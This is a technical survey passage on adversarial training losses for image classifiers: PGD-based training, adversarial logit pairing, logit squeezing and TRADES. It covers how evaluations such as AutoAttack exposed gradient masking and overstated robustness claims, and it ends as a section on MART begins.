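# Variants of the adversarial training objective: logit pairing, MART and related methods

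## The adversarial training loss and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training makes an image classifier more resistant to deliberate tampering with its input. A neural network that labels photographs correctly will usually mislabel the same photographs after an attacker shifts each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, lists an ordinarily trained network that labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but 0.0% under attack. Adversarial training trains the network on such altered images, with their correct labels, so that it learns to label those correctly too.

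From 2018 on, many researchers kept the adversarial training procedure but changed the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. It is hard to tell whether a given change helped, because the only practical way to measure robustness is to attack the network, and a weak attack makes any network look robust. Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with some from MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

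### What the attacker may do

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. A claim of robustness means little without a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Under the usual rule, either attack may change each pixel by at most the perturbation limit, $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, $\epsilon$ is normally 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 brightness scale. A white-box attacker knows the whole network, including its weights and defence, while a black-box attacker lacks this full knowledge and may only be able to submit images and see the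 outputs. Papers on these defences mostly claim white-box robustness, in keeping with the old security rule that a defence should not depend on keeping its method secret.

Carlini and colleagues concede that the per-pixel cap is unrealistic, since real attackers have no reason to obey it. They argue that it is still worth studying because a network that fails under this cap will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

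Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when a specified attack alters the images.

### Logits, probabilities and two ways of comparing them

For an image $x$ the network outputs one raw score per class, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and the largest logit decides the label. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and cross-entropy turns the probability of the correct class $y$ into a loss:

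$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y .$$

Suppose a classifier assigns logits of 2, 1 and 0 to three classes, and the first class is correct. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the cross-entropy is 0.41. If an attack swaps the first two logits, the predicted label changes and the cross-entropy rises to 1.41.

Cross-entropy compares a prediction with the true label. Several of the later losses also compare two predictions with each other, and for that they often use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution $q$ lies from another, $p$:

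$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the example, the divergence between the predictions before and after the attack is 0.42. The formula does not include the true label, so a network could bring the divergence to zero by making the same wrong prediction before and after the attack. The divergence also depends on the order of the distributions, so $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ generally differ.

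### The min-max objective

The version of adversarial training on which the later losses build comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the goal as a single formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\delta$ for the perturbation, and $L$ for the loss, typically cross-entropy. The inner maximization represents the attacker, who finds the permitted perturbation of each image that makes the loss as large as possible. The trainer then chooses weights that make this worst-case loss small on average, which is the outer minimization.

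Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The sign of the gradient at each pixel shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would raise the loss. PGD uses only the sign, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. For CIFAR-10, the training attack started from a random point within the limit and took seven steps of size 2, with a limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The trainer then updates the weights on the altered images as in ordinary training. The attack adds seven gradient computations per batch.

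Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, guarantees that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a descent direction for the whole objective. Its conditions do not quite hold here, because common network components are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues instead relied on experiments for evidence that adversarial training works. The loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much worse perturbations than PGD does.

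### Where the loss can change

Most later variants fit one template. Write $x_i'$ for the attacked copy of image $x_i$, and $f$ for the network's output:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(\tilde x_i), y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_i v_i\, D\big(f(x_i), f(x_i')\big).$$

Standard adversarial training sets $\tilde x_i = x_i'$, gives every image a weight of 1, and has no second sum ($\lambda = 0$).

The classification term, on the left, can use the clean image instead of the attacked one, or a loss other than cross-entropy. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (2020) replaces the cross-entropy in two existing losses with its own term and keeps the rest of each loss unchanged, so the parts of a loss can be changed separately.

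The pairing term, on the right, penalises the network for giving different outputs on an image and its attacked copy. The distance $D$ may be the squared difference between logits, as in adversarial logit pairing, or a KL divergence between probabilities, as in the 2019 loss TRADES. *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization* (2021) writes the TRADES divergence with the clean prediction first, but *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* puts the attacked prediction first.

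The weights $w_i$ and $v_i$ let some images count for more than others. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) applies one weighting function to two losses. In standard adversarial training, it multiplies the cross-entropy on the attacked image. In TRADES, it multiplies the pairing term and leaves the clean classification term unchanged. All weights stay at 1 for the initial epochs, because a network that has learned little is a poor guide to which images should get more weight.

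The later methods differ in these choices, and sometimes a new loss also changes the attack used in training, which the template does not show. In TRADES, for example, the inner search maximises the KL divergence from the clean prediction instead of the cross-entropy (*Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, 2021). A difference in results between two losses may therefore be partly due to the different attacks.

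### Why surviving an attack proves little

An attack that fools a network on an image shows that the network is not robust on that image. If the attack fails, a different one might still succeed, as Goodfellow (2018) pointed out in *New CleverHans Feature*. Accuracy under any given attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, this bound fell as the attack took more steps. The same network scored 56.1% against a single large gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

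Computing a network's exact robustness is NP-hard, even for networks with a single layer. Some methods certify a lower bound, but this bound is often far below the true value, particularly when the network was trained without certification.

The upper bound is looser when the attack works less well on the particular network, and gradient masking can make it very loose. Under gradient masking, a network's gradients mislead or stall the attack even though adversarial examples still exist within the limit. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks that worked around the masking broke six of them completely and the other partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on masking.

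Those seven defences masked gradients by design, for instance through random transformations or non-differentiable operations. Training can also mask gradients by accident. A network trained only on single-step attacks can end up with gradients that point in useless directions near each image. It then resists single-step attacks almost perfectly but fails against PGD. Carlini and colleagues therefore warn against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it. This warning applies to every loss built on PGD.

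Some symptoms indicate gradient masking. A black-box attack has less information than a white-box one and should do worse, so if it does better, the gradients are probably unreliable. Masking is also likely if a single-step attack beats an iterative one, or if an attack cannot reach 100% success even with an unlimited perturbation.

### AutoAttack

Checking for all this by hand takes skill, and it is usually done by the people who proposed the defence. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addresses this with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks whose settings are the same for every network. AutoAttack remains the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

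Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which replaces PGD's fixed step size with one that adapts during the search. The step starts at twice the perturbation limit, so the search ranges widely at first. In a 100-iteration run, the algorithm checks its progress after iterations 22, 41 and 57, and then at shorter intervals. At each check, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent moves raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving at the current step size. After halving, it resumes from the best point it has found. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six hand-set versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks.

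What separates the two versions is the loss they maximise. One uses cross-entropy, which has a weakness that shows in its gradient:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

As $p_y$ approaches 1, every coefficient goes to zero. Multiplying the logits in the earlier example by 1000 doesn't change their order, so the network assigns the same label to every image and the same perturbations fool it. But the second class now has probability $e^{-1000}$, which a computer stores as zero, so PGD has no direction to move in. Large logits alone can therefore make a network look robust. In one CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested, the gradient was zero in almost every pixel until they divided the logits by a constant.

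The other version of Auto-PGD therefore maximises the difference-of-logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j \ne y} z_j \;-\; z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the strongest rival's lead over the correct class, which is negative as long as the label is right. Dividing by another difference of logits cancels any common scale, so the example gives $-0.5$ both before and after the multiplication by 1000, and $+0.5$ once the attack has swapped the top two logits. AutoAttack runs a targeted form of this loss against the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. On the model with the vanishing gradients, the cross-entropy version left a robust accuracy of 79.67% and the ratio version 41.16%.

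*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces FAB, the third attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. At each iteration, FAB approximates the boundary between two classes by a flat surface and moves towards that surface while staying close to the original image. Once across, it steps back towards the original to look for a smaller perturbation. It has no step size to tune, and rescaling the logits does not affect it.

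The last is Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), which uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels, checks the class scores, and keeps the change if the correct class's lead over the other classes has shrunk. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. Because the attack needs only the scores, masked gradients cannot stall it.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Goodfellow had shown why attacks should be combined per image, using a test set of two images and two attacks, where each attack fools the network on a different image. Each attack alone gives an error rate of 50%, but an attacker who can pick the better attack for each image gets 100%.

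Croce and Hein first ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8. The exception, which had originally been tested using PGD with 180 restarts, differed by 0.03 points. Several defences that had claimed to be the best available were weaker than Mądry and colleagues' original method, whose accuracy fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. The conjecture that PGD finds nearly the worst perturbation was therefore fairly accurate for the network it came from, but it did not hold in general. On one model, the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD left accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack in the set did, while the ratio version was never more than 12 points behind the best attack.

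*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) provides a leaderboard based on AutoAttack. It accepts only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients and classify without randomness or an optimisation loop. Each entry lists clean accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the lowest robust accuracy reached by any known attack, any use of extra training data, and a warning if the AutoAttack figure may be unreliable.

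Ranking models by their lowest known robust accuracy can change the order. One CIFAR-10 entry scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but an attack adapted to its architecture lowers that to 73.10%, behind another entry at 73.71%. A third entry fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when the evaluators restarted Square Attack thirty times.

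## Logit pairing and how its robustness claim failed

By early 2018, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training had held up on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but nobody had shown that it worked on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) scaled it up and added a pairing term to the loss. They reported seven times the robust accuracy of their adversarially trained baseline. Within months, other researchers had taken a released model and reduced its accuracy under attack to almost zero, and later experiments showed that the baseline could have been much stronger.

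### Three losses

Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) starts from a mixed form of adversarial training, in which the network learns to classify both the clean images and their attacked copies. Kannan and colleagues preferred the mixture because it kept clean accuracy high. ALP then adds the squared distance between the two sets of logits. With $f$ for the logits, and up to constant factors, the loss is

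$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \Big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x_i),y_i)+\mathrm{CE}(f(x_i'),y_i)+\lambda\,\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|^2\Big].$$

They added the extra term because ordinary adversarial training leaves out some information. It teaches the network to label an attacked photograph of a cat as a cat, but nothing in the loss connects that photograph to the original. Pairing the logits adds this connection. They hoped this would steer the network towards meaningful features, such as the position of the ears, and away from whatever the attack had changed.

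In the earlier example, the clean logits are (2, 1, 0) and the attacked logits are (1, 2, 0). The squared distance between them is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and the KL divergence between the two predictions is 0.42. Adding 3 to every attacked logit gives (4, 5, 3). This doesn't change the softmax probabilities or the KL divergence, but it raises the squared distance to 4 + 16 + 9 = 29. ALP therefore penalises a difference that has no effect on the prediction.

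On MNIST, ALP consistently beat a KL-based penalty borrowed from a method for learning from unlabelled images. Kannan and colleagues suggested that the constraint on the average logit might help training, or that the gradients of the KL divergence might become too small to be useful. They did not test either explanation.

Clean logit pairing began as a control experiment. It applies the same penalty to randomly chosen pairs of clean images and uses no attacks. The paired images usually belong to different classes, so the penalty punishes the network for telling classes apart. The method nevertheless produced high robust accuracy on MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

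Kannan and colleagues suspected that the penalty worked by keeping the logits small, so that the network did not become overconfident. They tested this idea with a third loss, logit squeezing, which drops the pairs and penalises the size of the logits directly:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \Big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\,\|f(x_i)\|^2\Big].$$

For logits of (2, 1, 0), the penalty is 5λ. Clean pairing and squeezing worked best with Gaussian noise added to the training images. Both take only slightly longer than ordinary training, whereas adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes roughly ten times as long.

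### The reported gains

ALP beat mixed adversarial training on all three datasets that Kannan and colleagues tried, though only the ImageNet gain was large.

| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Attack steps | Mixed adversarial training | With ALP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.5/255 | 40 | 93.2% | 96.4% |
| SVHN | 12/255 | 10 | 44.4% | 46.9% |
| ImageNet | 16/255 | at most 10 | 3.9% | 27.9% |

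The cheap methods came fairly close to adversarial training. Squeezing reached 86.4% on MNIST, and clean pairing reached 39.1% on SVHN.

The ImageNet figures are the lowest accuracy across a suite of targeted attacks. Kannan and colleagues used targeted attacks because ImageNet contains many near-identical classes, such as similar breeds of dog, and an untargeted attack can succeed just by making the model mistake one for another. Their abstract reports that accuracy improved from 1.5% to 27.9%, but in their results table the 1.5% is the accuracy of an earlier defence, and their own adversarial training scored 3.9%.

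Ten steps is not many for a limit this large. The largest step size tried was 2/255, so the attack could move a pixel by at most 20/255, while the permitted range is 32/255 wide. A pixel that started near one end of the range could not reach the other.

### The attack on a released model

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested an ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released with their code. The released evaluation script ran PGD for 20 steps by default, and accuracy dropped significantly when Engstrom and colleagues raised this to 100. They then ran their own standard PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps. Within the original perturbation limit of 16/255, this attack made the model output the attacker's chosen class 98.6% of the time and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy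 to 0.1%. An ordinarily trained network also scores about zero at this limit, so the model had gained essentially no robustness.

To see why the shorter attack had failed, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images. Around some images, the ALP model's loss surface was bumpier than an ordinary network's, and the loss was lower close to the image. PGD needed more steps to succeed on this surface. This is a mild form of gradient masking, because running the same attack for longer overcomes it.

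Engstrom and colleagues also pointed out two ways in which ALP departs from the min-max objective. It trains the classifier on clean images as well as adversarial ones, and Kannan and colleagues used targeted attacks during training, which do not generally find the perturbation that raises the loss most. Targeted attacks may be a sensible way to measure accuracy on ImageNet, but they are easier to resist than untargeted ones, so Engstrom and colleagues saw no reason to train on them.

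Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) noted in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that the result concerns a single model, whose classification term used only clean images. Kannan and colleagues had mainly recommended the mixed version. They acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but said that the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released and were still investigating. Nobody appears to have published a test of those models since.

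### How good was the ImageNet baseline?

The original models were not released and cannot be tested directly, but Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a new network with the mixed version of ALP, following the published settings closely. It scored 38.1% against ten steps of PGD, better than the 30.2% that Kannan and colleagues had reported for the same architecture against a wider set of attacks. Against 2,000 steps, it scored 2.1%. The mixed version therefore fails too, at least with the original training recipe, so the dispute over which models produced the published figures matters less than it first seemed.

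The 3.9% baseline was also misleading. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) ran plain adversarial training on ImageNet with the same perturbation limit and randomly chosen target classes. They trained only on attacked images, using a 30-step attack and 128 GPUs. Without any pairing term, a 101-layer network scored 49.7% against ten steps of PGD, compared with the 27.9% reported for ALP. A 152-layer network scored 52.5% against ten steps and 39.2% against 2,000. But clean accuracy fell to 62.3%, from 78.9% with ordinary training, while Kannan and colleagues had kept about 72%.

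Xie and colleagues cautioned that this compares whole systems, since the architectures and implementations differed. Xie and Yuille mostly avoided this problem by training a 152-layer network and changing only the loss and the number of steps in the training attack. The table gives accuracy against 2,000-step PGD.

| Steps in training attack | Attacked images only | Clean and attacked images | Clean and attacked images, with ALP |
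|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.2% | 20.9% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 38.2% | 13.6% | 19.2% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

With a ten-step training attack, the length Kannan and colleagues used, pairing adds 0.1 points, while leaving out the clean images adds more than 33. Pairing helps somewhat when the training attack is longer, but the gain never comes close to offsetting the loss from including clean images.

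Xie and Yuille traced the damage to batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using their mean and variance across a batch. Clean and attacked images have noticeably different statistics, so shared values suit neither. Keeping separate statistics for each raised the result of mixed training with a 30-step attack from 20.9% to 38.3%. Adding ALP then lowered it to 35.3%, although ALP improved results by one or two points when the training attacks were shorter. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, mixed training did no damage even with shared statistics, so the problem may be specific to large perturbations on a hard dataset.

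### Harder attacks on the smaller datasets

Mosbach and colleagues tested all three losses on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They trained their own models for clean pairing and squeezing because Kannan and colleagues had released none. They suspected that PGD's usual settings were too weak for these networks, so they searched over step sizes and numbers of steps. They then restarted the attack from many random points and counted an image as correctly classified only if every restart failed.

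On MNIST, under PGD with the usual settings (40 steps of 2.55 on the 0–255 scale), the squeezed network had 70.6% accuracy and the clean-paired one 62.4%. These figures fell to 39.0% and 29.1% with 200 steps of size 50, and to 5.0% and 4.1% with 10,000 restarts. The loss surfaces had many local peaks where PGD could get stuck, and for some images only a few starting points led to an adversarial example. SPSA, which doesn't use the network's gradients, exposed the problem much less well from a single start, leaving accuracy at 54.1% and 44.8%.

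Results were similar on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the usual one. Accuracy under attack fell from 27.0% to 1.7% for logit squeezing and from 2.8% to zero for clean logit pairing. On Tiny ImageNet, both ended below 1%. The two low-compute methods had made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

ALP did better. The next table gives accuracy under the strongest PGD attack in each case. For Tiny ImageNet, the training attacks targeted the network's least likely class, and the test attacks targeted a random class.

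| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and attacked images | 88.2% | 7.3% | 9.4% |
| The same, with ALP | 89.9% | 10.5% | 13.5% |
| Attacked images only | 88.0% | 6.7% | 16.3% |
| The same, with ALP | 85.7% | 6.4% | 16.5% |

Pairing helped whenever the classification term included clean images, as in Xie and Yuille's experiments with ordinary batch normalisation. Without clean images, pairing added almost nothing. Its 0.2-point advantage on Tiny ImageNet was a difference of two images, because Mosbach and colleagues tested on 1,000, and clean accuracy fell by 4.2 points. Pairing plausibly makes up for part of the weaker training signal in the mixed version, which would be a much smaller achievement than improving on adversarial training at its best.

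The version that Engstrom and colleagues had attacked, which used clean images in the classification term and adversarial copies only in the pairing term, had an accuracy under attack of 88.9% on MNIST, 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.8% on Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure was the best in the comparison for that dataset. A Tiny ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released, fine-tuned from full ImageNet, fell from 31.8% to 3.6%.

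Mosbach and colleagues also tried untargeted attacks during training on Tiny ImageNet, in line with Engstrom and colleagues' second objection. In mixed training, this raised robust accuracy from 9.4% to 17.9%, and ALP raised it further to 20.1% but lowered clean accuracy by 17 points. But when the network trained only on attacked images, untargeted attacks reduced robust accuracy from 16.3% to 12.5%, so the objection seems right for the mixed loss but doesn't generalise to training on attacked images alone.

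The released Tiny ImageNet model did prove more stable under ordinary disturbances such as noise, blur and weather. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) measured how often a network's prediction flips as such a disturbance changes, and found that fine-tuning with ALP cut this rate by 41%.

### Pairing as a way of shrinking logits

If pairing random images could look effective, perhaps ALP's own gains had little to do with matching an image to its attacked copy. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, made this argument by expanding the squared distance:

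$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|^2=\|f(x)\|^2-2\,f(x)^{\top}f(x')+\|f(x')\|^2.$$

Only the middle term compares the two sets of logits. The outer terms apply logit squeezing, one to the clean image and the other to the attacked one. In the running example, the three terms are 5, −8 and 5, which sum to 2. The network can reduce this penalty without becoming more consistent. For example, halving all the logits cuts the distance from 2 to 0.5 but leaves both predicted labels unchanged.

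On CIFAR-10, ALP shrank the logits, lowering their variance from 8.31 to 4.02. When Summers and Dinneen added logit squeezing to adversarial training without ALP, they got slightly more than half of ALP's improvement against a ten-step attack. Adding squeezing to ALP made results worse, as one would expect if ALP already had the same effect.

Why small logits should help at all is less obvious. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, treated the network as linear near each image and estimated the perturbation needed to turn the correct class $y$ into another class $j$:

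$$\epsilon \approx \frac{z_y-z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_j\|_1}.$$

The numerator is the correct class's lead, and the denominator is how fast an attacker can reduce it. Dividing every logit by ten shrinks both equally and leaves the ratio unchanged, so squeezing can help only if it shrinks the gradients proportionally more than the lead. Adversarial training has this effect, but squeezing alone does not. On MNIST, squeezing gave 0.00% accuracy under PGD unless the training images also contained Gaussian noise.

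Shafahi and colleagues proposed logit squeezing with noise as a replacement for adversarial training. One of their CIFAR-10 networks had 52.30% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD, compared with 45.84% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. But its accuracy fell to 49.86% with nine restarts and to 40.94% with 1,000 steps, and they conceded that it was less robust than the adversarially trained network under such strong attacks. They still recommended squeezing for its speed and higher clean accuracy.

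Logit squeezing looks more useful when added to adversarial training. In *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) tested it on CIFAR-10 with the targeted version of Auto-PGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack. Accuracy under attack was 0.0% with squeezing alone, 46.1% with adversarial training alone, and 47.4% with both. They tuned the strength of the penalty separately for each attack and trained only one network per setting, so some of the 1.3-point gain may be due to chance.

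Later literature tends to treat all these methods alike. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), for example, describes both ALP and squeezing as unreliable because they lead to overestimated robustness. That description is fair for squeezing on its own and for the ImageNet claim about ALP. On CIFAR-10, at close to the usual perturbation limit, ALP's overestimate and its gain are both smaller. Summers and Dinneen trained on attacked images only and measured 48.3% accuracy for ALP against 1,000 steps of PGD, compared with 45.2% for plain adversarial training. Against SPSA, on a sample of 1,000 images, the figures were 46.1% and 45.4%. They concluded that ALP was probably masking gradients in a way that even 1,000 steps of PGD could not detect, but they still counted the remaining 0.7 points, or seven images, as a real gain.

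## TRADES and MART: pairing probabilities and weighting misclassified examples

TRADES, proposed by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, keeps the pairing term but compares probabilities instead of logits. Its lead over Mądry and colleagues' model barely shrank under AutoAttack. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, proposed MART, which gives the pairing term more weight on images that the network gets wrong. They reported higher robust accuracy for MART than for TRADES, but TRADES did better under stronger attacks.

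### Two kinds of error

Zhang and colleagues split robust error, the complement of robust accuracy, into two parts:

$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}.$$

The natural error is the share of images that the network gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of a decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across. The main TRADES network for CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 84.92%, so its natural error is 15.08%. It classifies 53.08% of images correctly under AutoAttack, so its boundary error is at least 31.84%.

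Reducing either natural error or robust error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give the example of points on a line whose labels alternate in strips of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the strips exactly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that gives every point the same label has a natural error and a robust error of 50%.

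Neither error can be minimised directly, because a count of mistakes gives gradient descent nothing to follow. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues proved an upper bound made of smooth losses, and showed that no tighter bound holds for every data distribution and classifier. They extended it to more classes without a proof. With $p(x)$ for the softmax probabilities, the loss in common use is

$$\mathrm{CE}(p(x),y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big).$$

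(Zhang and colleagues write the weight as $1/\lambda$.) In the running example, with clean logits of (2, 1, 0) and attacked logits of (1, 2, 0), the cross-entropy is 0.41 and the KL divergence is 0.42. At $\lambda = 6$, the loss is 2.93, and most of it comes from the pairing term.

The training attack runs PGD on the KL divergence. At the clean image, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and PGD would not move. TRADES therefore adds a tiny amount of random noise first. The attack doesn't use the true label, which enters the loss only through the clean image.

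Like TRADES, the ALP model that Engstrom and colleagues broke was trained to classify only clean images. But ALP took its perturbations from an attack on the classification loss, whereas TRADES searches for the perturbation that most increases the pairing term, which training then reduces.

A larger weight $\lambda$ increases accuracy under attack but lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 and then to 5 increased accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 44.7% and then to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.0% and then to 81.7%.

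Zhang and colleagues got their main result with $\lambda = 6$ and WideResNet-34-10, a 34-layer network with ten times the usual width. Its accuracy was 56.61% against 20 steps of PGD and 56.43% against 1,000, so longer attacks did not break it the way they had broken ALP.

Croce and Hein later used AutoAttack to measure the robust accuracy of TRADES at 53.08%. The strongest single attack, Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits ratio loss, reduced accuracy to 53.10%, while the cross-entropy version reduced it to 55.28%. Square Attack reduced it only to 59.43%, which gave no sign of gradient masking. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model fell by a similar amount, from 47.04% to 44.04%, so the lead of TRADES shrank only from 9.4 points to 9.0.

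### How much of the lead was early stopping?

The loss may not be the main reason for that lead. Rice and Wong (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training overfits badly. After a certain point, further training keeps lowering the loss on attacked training images while raising it on attacked test images. Using an earlier checkpoint was enough for plain PGD training to match the best methods of the time.

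*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that after 200 epochs of plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network resisted PGD on 84% of the training images but only 43% of the test images. Its accuracy on attacked test images had peaked at epoch 103, just after the first cut in the learning rate.

According to Wang and colleagues, the published TRADES figure is the best result reached during training, so a fair baseline should also report its best result. On RobustBench, Rice and Wong's early-stopped network scores 53.42%, slightly above TRADES, though it is twice as wide and the TRADES entry uses a marginally smaller perturbation limit (0.031 instead of 8/255). Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested both methods at 8/255 in *Imbalanced Gradients*. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.54% for TRADES and 52.34% for early stopping, so almost all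 of the nine-point lead disappears.

Ordinary tuning makes a bigger difference than the remaining gap. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) retrained TRADES with a weight decay of 0.0005 instead of 0.0002, which pulls the weights slightly more strongly towards zero. This raised its AutoAttack score from 53.08% to about 54% with the same architecture.

TRADES may have a benefit that early stopping lacks. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* found that early stopping gave the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but not the highest test robustness. It ended training when the network resisted attacks on only about 60% of its training images. TRADES and MART also narrowed the gap compared with plain adversarial training, so they probably work partly by limiting overfitting.

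### Training runs that mask gradients

TRADES can also fail outright, depending on its settings. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 several times with different random seeds. At $\lambda = 3$, one normal run scored 24.4% against ten steps of PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another run with identical settings scored higher against PGD, at 28.7%, but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Square Attack alone reduced the second run's accuracy to 12.2%, far below its PGD score, which is a clear symptom of gradient masking.

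The study counted a run as unstable when accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. With a batch size of 256, this happened in all ten CIFAR-100 runs at $\lambda = 1$, in seven of ten at $\lambda = 3$ and in none at $\lambda = 6$. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common. It was rare on CIFAR-10, with one unstable run out of six at $\lambda = 1$ and none at 3 or 6. The usual CIFAR-10 setting of $\lambda = 6$ therefore looks safe, and the 53.08% was measured with AutoAttack in any case.

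The proposed explanation is that the network learns to make the training attack fail. The pairing term can shrink because the network's output has become consistent under perturbation, or because gradient steps no longer find the perturbations that would change it much. In some epochs of an unstable run, accuracy was higher on attacked training images than on clean ones, which should not happen if the attack works. Some runs recovered on their own after one unusually large weight update. The study imitated this by adding noise to the first ten batches of an epoch whenever the attack had stopped converging properly. The repaired runs averaged 24.5% accuracy under PGD and 20.0% under AutoAttack, about the same as normal runs.

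### Why MART singles out misclassified images

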